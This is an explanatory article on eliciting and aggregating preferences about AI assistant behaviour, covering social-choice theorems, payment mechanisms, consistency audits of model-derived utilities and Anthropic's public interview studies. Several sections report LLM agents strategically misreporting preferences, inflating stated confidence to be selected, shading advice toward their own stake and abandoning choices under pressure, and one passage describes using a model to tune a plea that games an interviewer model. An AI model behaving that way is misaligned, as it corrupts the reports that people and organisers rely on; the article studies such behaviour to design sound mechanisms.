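Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main result for rankings, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. The theorem covers rules that pick one winner without using chance, where at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Under any such rule, there is some situation where somebody gains by lying, unless one fixed person always gets their way.

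Choosing a member at random partly solves the problem of exaggeration. The organiser could draw a name from a hat and adopt that person's favourite rule, a procedure called random dictatorship. Nobody has a reason to lie, because an answer matters only if its author's name is drawn, and then the truth gets them what they want. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) credits Gibbard with showing in 1977 that, when rankings have no ties, no other kind of procedure is both strategyproof and certain to avoid options that everyone likes less than some alternative.

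Numbers might seem to allow something better, but Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that they don't if all of these conditions hold:

- There are at least three possible outcomes, and the rule may choose between them by lottery.
- Nobody pays or receives money.
- People may have any utilities, and they value a lottery at its average utility.
- Honesty is each person's best choice whatever the others report.
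- If everyone has the same favourite, it wins for certain.

Any such rule is a random dictatorship, which picks one person using chances fixed in advance and adopts that person's favourite. How much anyone cares makes no difference. (If people can have joint favourites, a weaker form of the result holds.) With equal chances, Ana's group would get refusal a third of the time and tailored advice the rest of the time. The group would never get general information, even if all three people valued it at 0.95, because it is nobody's favourite.

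Hylland never published the proof. Dutta, Peters and Sen gave a new one in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (2007) and corrected a step in it the following year. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) reaches a related conclusion without the condition about shared favourites. If a voting rule without payments gives people no reason to lie and meets a continuity condition, it can use only the order of their preferences.

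Requiring honesty to be each person's best strategy whatever others say is strict. If it only has to be best on average, given what each person expects others to say, some rules that use how much people care do better than any rule that uses only rankings. But the proof assumes that people's tastes are independent and follow the same pattern.

The theorems also don't show how easy it is for voters to find a lie that benefits them. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues generated 300 elections in which such a lie existed, each with five voters and three to five options. Random ballots produced one only 22% of the time.

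### What changes in a conversation

To exaggerate on a form with lottery questions, Ana has to make up a number, but in a conversation she can tell a story, perhaps about an aunt who ended up in hospital after following a chatbot's advice. The story takes her no effort, and the organiser can't easily check it. If the interviewer model lowers her utility for tailored advice to 0.05 because of the story, the organiser can't tell from the transcript whether she was lying or just talks emphatically.

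However, the best lie is harder to work out. Ana could even get her favourite rule, refusal, by conveying 0.2 for general information and 0.1 for tailored advice, because the products would then be 0.12 for refusal, 0.084 for general information and 0.10 for tailored advice. To find that lie, she would need to know roughly what Ben and Chloe had said, which aggregation rule the organiser was using, and how the model would convert her words into numbers. The organiser can make this harder by keeping everyone's answers private until all the interviews are over.

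Ana could also have her own language model write the plea. It could draft ten versions and rate each as the interviewer might, and she could submit the one with the lowest score for tailored advice. If the interviewer runs on a widely available model, these ratings could be quite accurate. Eloquence would then be a poor guide to how much people care, and those who wrote their own honest answers would be at a disadvantage.

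Some evidence suggests that people adapt what they say to an AI that judges them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse found that people who expected an AI assessor, rather than a human one, emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions, apparently because they believed AI gives more weight to analytical qualities. The research was about how people describe themselves, for example when applying for a job, so it doesn't show that they exaggerate how much they care. Some people might even hide how strongly they feel, if they think a model gives weight only to unemotional reasoning.

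### Do people and models misreport when it pays?

Much of the evidence on misreporting comes from matching, in which people rank schools or jobs and a procedure assigns the places. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews experiments with human participants. Under a procedure called deferred acceptance, no applicant can gain by lying, but only about 55% of people ranked their options truthfully. The Boston procedure fills places permanently in each round, so an applicant whose first choice rejects them may find their second choice already full. Applicants can therefore gain by lying about their first choice. Many people did lie under this procedure, but often not in the way that would have helped them most.

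Hoshino and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in similar markets. Five agents applied for five places, each with full information about everyone's preferences and the procedure. Under deferred acceptance, the models reported their true preferences 95% of the time in the markets that allowed a comparison with people. Under the Boston procedure they often misreported them, and many of the agents that did so got better places at the expense of others.

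The models didn't always respond so well to incentives. Under a third procedure, top trading cycles, no participant can gain by lying, but Gemini was truthful in only about 70–90% of cases. Both models had full information about the other participants, which makes lying easier than it would be for an agent speaking for Ana. These experiments also used rankings, so they don't show whether models exaggerate how strong a preference is.

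*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question because its agents reported numbers. Six agents, running on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each found material for answering a web query and stated how likely it was to be relevant. A coordinator used the material from the two most confident agents. When the agents learned that being selected would benefit them, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating, 95.8% raised their stated confidence past the cutoff for selection.

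Rewarding accurate reports reduced the average exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues explain why with a simple condition. Exaggeration pays whenever

b > η × d²

where *b* is the benefit of selection, *d* is the size of the exaggeration and η is the weight on accuracy. The penalty for a small lie is tiny because it depends on the square of *d*, but a small lie near the cutoff still earns the whole benefit. Ana is in the same position, since she needs to understate her utility by only a little more than 0.04 to change the group's decision.

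Some exaggeration by models is regular enough to undo. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models that knew a fact and had a stake in what a listener did with it. By default, they reported the true value plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. But an organiser doesn't know how much Ana is exaggerating. Adding 0.10 to everyone's numbers as a precaution would also raise an honest answer of 0.25 to 0.35.

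A model's stated reasons may not reveal whether it is misreporting. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), language models' bids differed from their true value for an item by about $3.20 on average. Prompting the models to consider the worst case raised the share that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, but their bids barely changed. Two simpler interfaces reduced the average difference to $1.95 and $1.29, with little or no change in the stated reasoning. The evidence for these improvements is weaker after accounting for the study's twenty interventions.

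### Equal scales and limited budgets

A simple defence is to rescale everyone's utilities to the same range, which stops people from winning a utilitarian sum by reporting enormous numbers. But rescaling makes no difference under the Nash rule, and Ana's 0.15 is already on the right scale, so it doesn't affect her lie.

Another option is to give everyone 100 points to divide among the rules. If they divide them in proportion to their true utilities, tailored advice gets about 115, general information 93 and refusal 92. Ana can do better by putting all 100 on refusal, which then wins by about 135 to 100. If Ben and Chloe respond by putting all their points on tailored advice, it wins by 200 to 100. Everyone is then just voting for their favourite, and the points no longer show how much anyone cares.

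A budget works better if it covers many decisions, because points that Ana uses on medical questions are no longer available for privacy or cost. In quadratic voting, casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits, so with 100 credits Ana could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. This discourages putting everything on one issue, but she can still gain by using fewer credits on issues where she expects others to vote her way. The organiser also has to decide which issues share a budget, and someone who cares deeply about most of them gets no more credits than someone who cares about only one.

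### Charging people for their influence

Hylland's result does not apply to mechanisms that use payments, because they don't meet one of its conditions. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, people state what each option is worth to them in money, and the option with the highest total wins. Each person then pays for any loss their participation causes the others.

Suppose each member's favourite rule is worth $100 to them, and the other rules are worth less in proportion to their utilities. Tailored advice wins with a total of $225. Without Ben, refusal would have won, because it is worth $140 to Ana and Chloe together and tailored advice is worth only $125 to them. Ben therefore pays the $15 difference. Chloe pays $5 for the same reason, and Ana pays nothing. If Ana claimed that refusal was worth $160 to her, it would win with $230, but the total for Ben and Chloe would fall from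 $200 to $70. Ana would then pay $130 for a rule that is really worth only $75 more to her than tailored advice.

The payments make honesty the best choice for each person acting alone, but Ben and Chloe could cheat together. If both claimed that tailored advice was worth $200, it would still win if either one's answer were left out, so neither would pay anything. The mechanism also maximises the sum of money values instead of the Nash product, so it gives more weight to people who can afford to pay more. The money has to leave the group, because returning it in a way that depended on people's answers could give them a new reason to lie.

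People also find it hard to name dollar amounts. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, instead ask each participant to choose between pairs of options. A statistical model estimates everyone's costs from these choices, and the estimates determine the payments. Asking four times as many questions roughly halves their upper limit on what anyone can gain by lying. But the method assumes that people's costs depend in a simple way on known features, and it was tested in a numerical simulation of an electricity market.

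### Paying for honest answers

Zhou and colleagues reduced their agents' exaggeration by rewarding accuracy and cancelling the benefit of being selected. They also gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. The share crossing the cutoff was 75.3% when they rewarded accuracy alone, 2.1% when they also cancelled the benefit, and 0.8% when agents also had to pay for displacing others.

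This required the coordinator to know what selection was worth to each agent and to check at least some of the material afterwards. In a simulation, when the estimated benefit was off by 5%, fewer than half the selections matched those that honest reports would have produced. An organiser can't meet either requirement with Ana, because the interview is meant to find out what she would gain from a different rule, and no later event will show whether her utility was really 0.25.

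Peer prediction tries to do without such checks by scoring people's reports against each other. In a version for written answers, a language model could estimate how likely Ben's text is before and after reading Ana's:

Ana's score = log₂ P(Ben's text | Ana's text) − log₂ P(Ben's text)

If Ana's text doubles the model's estimate of how likely Ben's text is, she earns one point. When other people are honest and the model's estimates are accurate, she gets the best expected score by being honest. This could work well for shared facts, such as whether the assistant gave wrong answers last month. It is much less suitable for personal tastes, because knowing whether Ana dislikes tailored advice a little or a lot may barely help predict what Ben will write. The reward for honesty would then be too small to outweigh what she gains by changing the decision. People could also earn high scores by agreeing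 on a script in advance, since their texts would then predict each other very well.

### Asking more questions

An interviewer model can test a claim in ways that a form can't. If Ana says tailored advice would be barely better than no assistant, the model can ask whether she has used such advice elsewhere, or offer her a draw with 20 winning tickets instead. A careless liar may contradict herself, but a careful one can answer every question as someone with a utility of 0.15 would, perhaps with help from her own model. Honest people also contradict themselves, since the wording of a lottery question can affect the answer, so treating every contradiction as a lie would penalise people who find the questions difficult.

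The organiser could make the answers matter by sometimes holding a real draw. Suppose the number of winning tickets is random and Ana gets either the draw or tailored advice, whichever she said she would prefer. If she claims a utility of 0.20 instead of 0.25, she gets the option she likes less only when there are between 20 and 25 winning tickets, for an average loss of 0.00125. The same lie gains her 0.25 in the group's decision. To remove her incentive to lie, the organiser would have to replace the group's decision with a real draw more than 99% of the time. As with Zhou and colleagues' agents, a small lie near a cutoff gains far more than it loses.

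### Using only the order of preferences

If a rule ignores intensity, nobody can gain by exaggerating it, but people can still lie about how they rank the options. Suppose each member's first choice gets two points, their second choice one and their third choice none. With honest rankings, tailored advice gets four points, general information three and refusal two. If Ana lies and ranks general information first, it ties with tailored advice.

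Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* what a decision rule must do to remove every reason to lie. For each member of the group, the other members' reports must determine a menu of outcomes, and the rule must choose the one that member likes best. Nothing a member reports can change her own menu, so she can't gain by lying. Few rules can do this for every member at once. A full description of the rules that qualify is still an open problem, even in the classical case of lotteries over a few options.

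One way to stop people from gaining by exaggerating, when an AI system has to satisfy many people, is to divide the system's behaviour into separate choices, record only which way each person leans on each choice, and decide each one by vote. This is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, if each person's utility is the sum of what the separate choices are worth to them. Hylland's result doesn't apply under that condition, because it assumes that people may have any utilities.

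Ana's group could vote separately on whether the assistant may explain medicine in general and whether it may also tailor its advice. Ben and Chloe would say yes to both, so tailored advice would win, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But Ana's objection would count the same whether tailored advice mildly annoyed her or bothered her so much that she would almost rather have no assistant. Voting this way would prevent exaggeration by ignoring how much each person cares, which is what the interviews were meant to find out.

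### What nobody has tested with people

No published experiment seems to have studied people who talk to an interviewer model, know that their answers will affect a group's decision, and can gain by exaggerating. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, for example, assumes that the bidders in its auctions are truthful. So it is unclear whether people would exaggerate more in conversation than on a form, or how often probing questions would reveal it.

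Researchers could find out by paying participants according to which option wins. Someone in Ana's position might get $10 for refusal, $5 for general information and $2.50 for tailored advice, so the researchers would know the true values in advance. They could randomly assign people to a form, an interviewer model, or an interviewer model with their own model to help them. Half of each group would know their answers affected the result, and the other half would know a coin toss decided it. The difference between the halves would show how much people exaggerate for strategic reasons. But preferences that come from a payment table lack the personal history that can make a plea convincing, so the researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a decision participants really care about.

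## Checking the numbers when there is no true answer to compare them with

A real organiser has no list of true utilities like the one for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and no very good substitute for it. People often leave their rankings unfinished, as participants did when sorting 50 tasks, and their answers vary from one day to the next.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this variation by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Their two studies had 30 and 82 participants, with up to ten sessions each over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session. When almost everyone agreed about a pair, people hardly ever changed their answers. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the case difficult. Misclicks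 probably explain little of this, because participants in the second study could go back and change a choice but did so in fewer than 2% of trials.

If Ana formed her preference during the interview, there was no earlier number for it to match. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that preferences that develop this way can be much harder to model.

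An organiser can still look for signs that the numbers are wrong. The following checks can reveal some problems, but none can prove that a number is right.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Numbers that contradict each other | Consistent numbers that don't fit the person |
| Held-out choices | Predictions no better than a guess about people in general | Wrong gaps between utilities, if no choice involves a draw |
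| Test-retest agreement | How much people's own answers vary | A bias that affects every answer the same way |
| Agreement between models | Numbers that depend on the choice of model | Errors that the models share |
| Reading the numbers back | Mistakes the person notices | Mistakes the person accepts |
| Recalculating the decision | Whether plausible errors would change the winner | Kinds of error the organiser didn't try |

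### Two ways to ask for the same number

If a model's numbers describe a single set of preferences, different questions about those preferences should produce the same numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with prices. Most of them work at Cornell University, and several also developed the LISTEN algorithms.

They gave models a short description of a person's preferences, such as a traveller who mainly wants a low fare and will accept some inconvenience. They then asked two kinds of question. The first was the most that the person would pay for a single item. The second presented two offers, each an item with a price, and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find the offers equally good. The two are connected by a simple formula:

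price change = (value of second item − its price) − (value of first item − its price)

A positive answer means that the second offer is better, because it could cost more and still match the first.

Suppose a five-hour flight costs $300 and an eight-hour flight costs $200. A model estimates that the traveller would pay at most $420 for the short flight and $340 for the long one. The short flight is then worth $120 more than it costs, and the long one $140 more, so the long flight is the better offer by $20. But when the model compares the two offers directly, it estimates that the long flight would have to be $30 cheaper to match the short one. The two results are $50 apart and favour different flights.

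No pair of values fits all three answers. The closest fit puts the short flight at about $437 and the long one at about $323, which misses each answer by about $17.

Ford and colleagues also compared the direct answer with the sum of smaller steps. Suppose a third flight takes six and a half hours and costs $250. By the model's estimates, the third flight could cost $10 more and still match the short one, and the long flight would have to be $25 cheaper to match the third. These two steps add up to −$15, but the direct answer was −$30.

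### What the Cornell audit found

The audit covered flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three descriptions of a person's preferences for each. In July 2026, six models each answered 300 questions 15 times, without seeing their earlier answers. The dollar amounts in the table are the typical distance between a model's average answers and the closest-fitting set of values, like the $17 in the example. The percentages beside them give this distance as a share of the average price. The next two columns show how often the direct answer differed by more than chance from the sum of the steps (96 comparisons) and from the values of the single items (48 comparisons). The last column counts the comparisons in which the direct answer and the single-item values clearly favoured different offers.

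| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Differed from steps | Differed from single items | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 69% | 85% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 53% | 77% | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 39% | 83% | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 40% | 65% | 2 of 48 |
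| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 55% | 88% | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 6% | 42% | 1 of 48 |

For five of the models, statistical tests ruled out a single set of values for each of the nine descriptions, but for Qwen they did so for only four. Qwen's answers to the same question apparently varied more, which makes a contradiction harder to prove. Its errors for hotels were the largest of all, so the test results don't mean it was more consistent.

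The hotel results, which look alarming, were based on odd offers that combined three levels of quality with three prices, including a half-star room for $1,000 a night. The errors for flights and apartments were much smaller, though Ford and colleagues warn against comparing the three domains directly. Most of the contradictions wouldn't have changed which offer the model favoured.

In a side test with four sequences of offers, every model's sum was further from its direct answer, on average, with eight or sixteen small steps than with two big ones. An organiser who builds a scale from many small comparisons could accumulate errors in the same way.

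### Why repeated questions leave the error in place

It is tempting to ask a model the same question many times and take the average. Ford and colleagues show why this isn't enough by dividing each answer into three parts:

answer = value from the closest-fitting utilities + persistent discrepancy + random variation

Averaging reduces only random variation. If the organiser asked about the two flights a thousand times, the averages could settle at $420, $340 and −$30, and the $50 contradiction would remain.

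Consistent answers can also be wrong. If a model valued every flight at $300 for every traveller, it would pass both tests perfectly, but the organiser would learn nothing about what any traveller prefers. No people took part in the audit, so it can't show which kind of question produces answers closer to what a person wants. People's own stated prices also depend on how someone asks, and Ford and colleagues suggest putting the same questions to people to find out whether models are less consistent. The formula also assumes that budgets don't limit what people can pay. If the traveller has only $350 to spend, a model may fail the test because it correctly takes that limit into account.

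The same kind of check works for lottery questions. Suppose a model uses Ana's comments to estimate that, for her, general information is as good as a 50% chance of refusal, and tailored advice is as good as a 25% chance, with no assistant if the lottery is lost. Tailored advice should then be as good as a 50% chance of general information. If the model gives 40% instead, the utility of tailored advice becomes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and general information would win by 0.21 to 0.20. The organiser can't tell which answer is right, but now knows that the outcome depends on which question is used.

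### Held-out choices and the limits of people's consistency

A coherence check involves only the model, so the organiser also needs evidence from Ana. Held-out choices provide some, as in the tests with matched tasks and interview-based stand-ins. Nearly everybody prefers their favourite rule to having no assistant, so a model that predicts this choice correctly shows little about its accuracy. Predicting whether Ana would choose tailored advice or the draw with 21 winning tickets is a much better test, because that draw is the group's cutoff.

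People's inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their answers, but test-retest agreement isn't a strict ceiling. Suppose someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, about the rate Boerstler and colleagues found for controversial cases in their second study. If the answers vary independently, two of them will match 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time, but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 86% of the time. A model can therefore score higher than test-retest agreement without having seen the answers, and one that only equals it may still have room to improve.

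The limit also depends on the question. In the same study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in uncontroversial cases. Averaging these with controversial cases would make people look more consistent on the controversial ones than they are, and those are the cases where a group needs help. Stable answers can also be biased. If Ana always exaggerates small chances, she may give the same distorted answer to a lottery question today and next week.

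### When several models agree

A second model is easier to consult than a second person, but its agreement is much weaker evidence if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. In one test, 71 models answered a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

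Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to judging a preference. They compared the ratings with a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, because each one would count as an error for both models.

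A correlation that high severely limits what an average can achieve. If each model has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* models has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Suppose each model's estimate of Ana's utility is typically off by 0.10. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.65, averaging five models reduces the error only to 0.085, and adding more models can't reduce it below about 0.081. If the errors were independent, averaging five models would reduce it to 0.045.

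Majority votes have the same weakness. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting didn't reliably select the right answer.

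Agreement between one model's repeated answers is also weak evidence that the answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 per question in each run. Agreement was only weakly correlated with correctness. When GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

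Researchers could measure these errors because they had answers to compare with. They have none for Ana's utilities, so when models agree, researchers can't tell whether the models are right or have all misread her in the same way. If five models all put tailored advice at 0.35, they may all have taken "I could live with it" too literally. If the models disagreed, the organiser would at least know to go back to Ana.

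### Reading the numbers back

Asking Ana to check her own numbers may not catch the errors, because people overlook even large mistakes in what others tell them about their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. The explanation page showed only one reply, and four times per person it was secretly the one they had rejected. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details of the rejected reply.

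They might have noticed more swaps if the subject had mattered to them. Wu cites earlier research in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps in their own moral and political attitudes. But Wu also cites evidence that swaps can change people's later choices and even voting intentions.

A stand-in can't do this job for Chloe. Wu ran similar tests on 15 language models. When the experimenter pressed them to give up a choice, the median model did so about 91% of the time.

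A more promising approach is to let people edit what the model concludes about them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that infers what people care about from their choices and puts it into short statements. A language model proposes ten features that might matter, such as privacy and tradition in moral dilemmas, or humour and emotional depth in films. After each choice, the person sees statements about three of these features. In one version, people can keep or remove each statement. In another, they can change it to one of five levels, which for films range from wanting to skip that kind of film to loving it.

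The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices, and the system predicted each choice from the others. Predictions were more accurate with the ten named features than with ten random combinations of the data, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows how much people's edits added to that.

| Type of edit | Dilemmas, change in accuracy | Films, change in accuracy |
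|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove a statement | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (could be chance) |
| Choose one of five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The researchers tuned the settings afterwards, using different participants from those they tested on. In all four cases, people preferred the summary based on their edits to the one based only on their choices, even in the films version in which keeping and removing statements did not improve accuracy. An organiser should therefore accept edits as new evidence, but test whether the edited numbers predict held-out choices better than the old ones.

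### When people help to design their own agent

People may trust a model even more if they have helped to shape it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK each worked on an agent to represent their views on household energy. They filled in a survey, and GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description and compared the agent's answers with their own on three practice questions. If the answers differed too much, Fell had the description updated and tried again.

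Afterwards, ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But they hadn't seen its answers to a new set of questions, where the results were mixed. The agents did best when most people held the same view, which is when they needed to know least about the individual. They never took a neutral position, although people sometimes did, and they expressed strong opinions more often than people did. On numerical questions, people's answers varied widely but the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale, which would be a serious fault in an agent that estimates utilities.

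The errors also went in one direction on a question about charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent supported the idea and the owner opposed it. People worried about needing the car urgently, but the interviews hadn't covered cars, and the agents wrote mostly about benefits to the grid. No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent.

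Corrections could also go too far. One participant opposed cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households, so Fell added this to the agent's description. The agent then opposed a new proposal that involved such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about it.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. The practice questions usually ended in success because the agent got another try when it failed. People tend to recognise themselves in vague descriptions and to like things they have helped make. Some also preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, which produces agreement without making the agent more accurate about their original views.

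With 12 participants and no comparison group, the study can't establish that helping to design the agents caused participants to trust them. Some of the mismatches may also reflect ordinary changes in people's answers. Still, the study gives good reason to test an agent on questions that weren't used to design it, and not to count a participant's satisfaction as a test.

Asking participants to pick their own choices out of a line-up is a harder test than asking them to approve a single set. The organiser could show Ana three sets of choices, based on utilities of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 for tailored advice, and ask which set is hers. Only in the first set would she take the draw when it has 20 winning tickets, and only in the third would she take tailored advice when it has 30. If many participants did this and only about a third picked the set based on their own number, they would be doing no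 better than guessing, and their approval of a single set would be very little evidence that the number behind it was right.

### Whether the decision survives the errors

The organiser only needs numbers good enough to choose a rule, and can use the checks above to estimate how wrong the numbers might be. For example, if people's answers to a lottery question typically differ by 0.07 between two occasions, and the errors are independent, the typical error in one answer is 0.07/√2, or about 0.05.

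The next step is to add random errors of that size to everyone's utilities, calculate the winner, and repeat this many times. The table shows how often tailored advice would no longer win in Ana's group. It assumes each person's 0 and 1 are exact and the errors in the other numbers are independent and normally distributed.

| Typical error in each utility | Winner changes under the Nash rule | Winner changes under the sum |
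|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4% | Almost never |
| 0.05 | 25% | Almost never |
| 0.10 | 38% | 1% |

The decision is therefore safe under the sum but quite fragile under the Nash rule. Although the Nash products are close, the choice still matters to the members, because switching to general information would benefit Ana and hurt Ben and Chloe.

Errors that push everyone's numbers in the same direction don't cancel out, as random errors partly do. Suppose the model overstates every utility between 0 and 1 by 10%. The product for tailored advice rises from 0.25 to 0.275, because only Ana's number changes. For general information, all three numbers change, so the product rises from 0.21 to about 0.28 and is now the higher of the two. The organiser should therefore also try moving everyone's numbers in the same direction, especially if a single model produced them all.

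### A minimum set of checks

An organiser should run at least the following checks, and decide what counts as failure before seeing the results. The 10% and 5% thresholds are only reasonable starting points.

1. **Ask in two ways.** Get every number that could decide the outcome by two different routes. The check fails if the two results lead to different winners.
2. **Predict hidden choices.** Include choices between options and draws, and combine the results for as many people as possible. The check fails if the model does no better than giving everyone the same typical utilities.
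3. **Repeat the important questions.** Use a plain form a few days later. The check fails if people's answers typically change by more than it would take to change the winner, which for Ana's view of tailored advice is 0.04.
4. **Hold a line-up.** The check fails if people can't pick out their own numbers more often than chance.
5. **Recalculate the decision.** Use random errors of the size found in the other checks, then raise and lower everyone's numbers by 10%. The check fails if the winner changes in more than 5% of the random trials or after either shift.

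A second model is useful as an early warning, but its agreement shouldn't make up for a failure on this list.

Ana's group would fail the last check even if the typical error were only 0.02, because raising all the numbers by 10% changes the winner. Calling the model more times wouldn't solve this. The organiser could ask all three members to answer the lottery questions about the two leading rules again. Alternatively, the organiser could show them both rules, explain that the numbers can't be used to decide between them, and let the members choose.

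If Chloe is absent, she can't answer again or take part in a line-up. The organiser can only test her stand-in against records of her past choices, or test the method on other people. If neither is possible, the organiser should replace her numbers with a wide range and report every rule that could win for some values in that range.

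## Asking the public by chatbot how AI systems should behave

Ana, Ben and Chloe can talk to each other about how their shared assistant should behave, but a company that trains an assistant for millions of people has to decide this for users it will never meet. Since 2023, AI developers and researchers have been asking the public what they want from such systems. In the largest of these exercises, a language model conducted the interviews.

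### Eighty thousand interviews in a week

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, invited people with accounts on its website to talk to a version of Claude about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports 80,508 interviews from 159 countries and in 70 languages within one week. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever.

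The tool, called Anthropic Interviewer, works in three stages. Researchers first set the goals of a study, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to revise. Claude then interviews people in their own language, asking everyone the same main questions and follow-ups that depend on their answers. Finally, it sorts the transcripts into themes and picks out quotations, while researchers check and interpret the results.

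Each interview was meant to take 10–15 minutes. In *Anthropic Research Study*, a transcript one participant put online, the model first asked what the participant had last used a chatbot for. The main questions were what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values.

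Claude put each person's main wish into one category but could give their worries several labels. People raised 2.3 worries on average, and about 11% raised none. The table shows the five most common wishes and the five most common worries.

| Main wish | Share | Worry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
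| Life management | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Governance | 14.7% |

The percentages for worries count everyone who raised a subject, however much it mattered to them. Unreliability was the most common worry, but worry about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of someone's overall attitude to AI. Ranking the worries by how often people mentioned them could give quite a different order from ranking them by how much people cared.

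The interviews also contained little about how AI should behave when people want different things. Two of the less common worries were the most relevant. About 9,400 people (11.7%) thought AI was too restricted, and about 8,700 (10.8%) thought it was too permissive or agreeable, possibly with some people in both groups. A company that loosened its restrictions might please the first group and upset the second, but these counts don't measure how pleased or upset they would be.

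Anthropic published the percentages, comparisons between regions and a large collection of quotations. It says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, confirmed the importance of work already under way, and led to a further study of Claude's effects on people's wellbeing. It doesn't name any behaviour of Claude that it changed as a result.

### How a follow-up question changes the count

Many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what they hoped this would make possible, some turned out to want something else. Someone who had talked about automating emails might explain that they really wanted more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had made work more efficient, then described cooking with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

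This kind of question is useful because productivity is usually a means to something else. But it pushes everyone's answers from means to ends, and the category each answer falls into depends on when the interviewer stops asking. If Claude had accepted the first answer, the "professional excellence" category would probably have been larger and "time freedom" smaller. Anthropic doesn't say how many people's answers changed category. An organiser could record each person's first and last answers, then ask which one they would rather have a company act on.

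Someone's ultimate aim is also weak evidence of which rule they would prefer. Two people may both want more time with their children, but one may want an assistant that sends emails without asking, while the other insists on reading every email first.

### The same worries in an ordinary survey

*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more conventional survey. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over in November and December 2025, and Anthropic weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 and rated their worry about each of 20 possible harms on a five-point scale.

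Nearly half of respondents (48%) put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Job loss was the most common fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state. Anthropic concluded that Americans differed mostly in how strongly they held their views.

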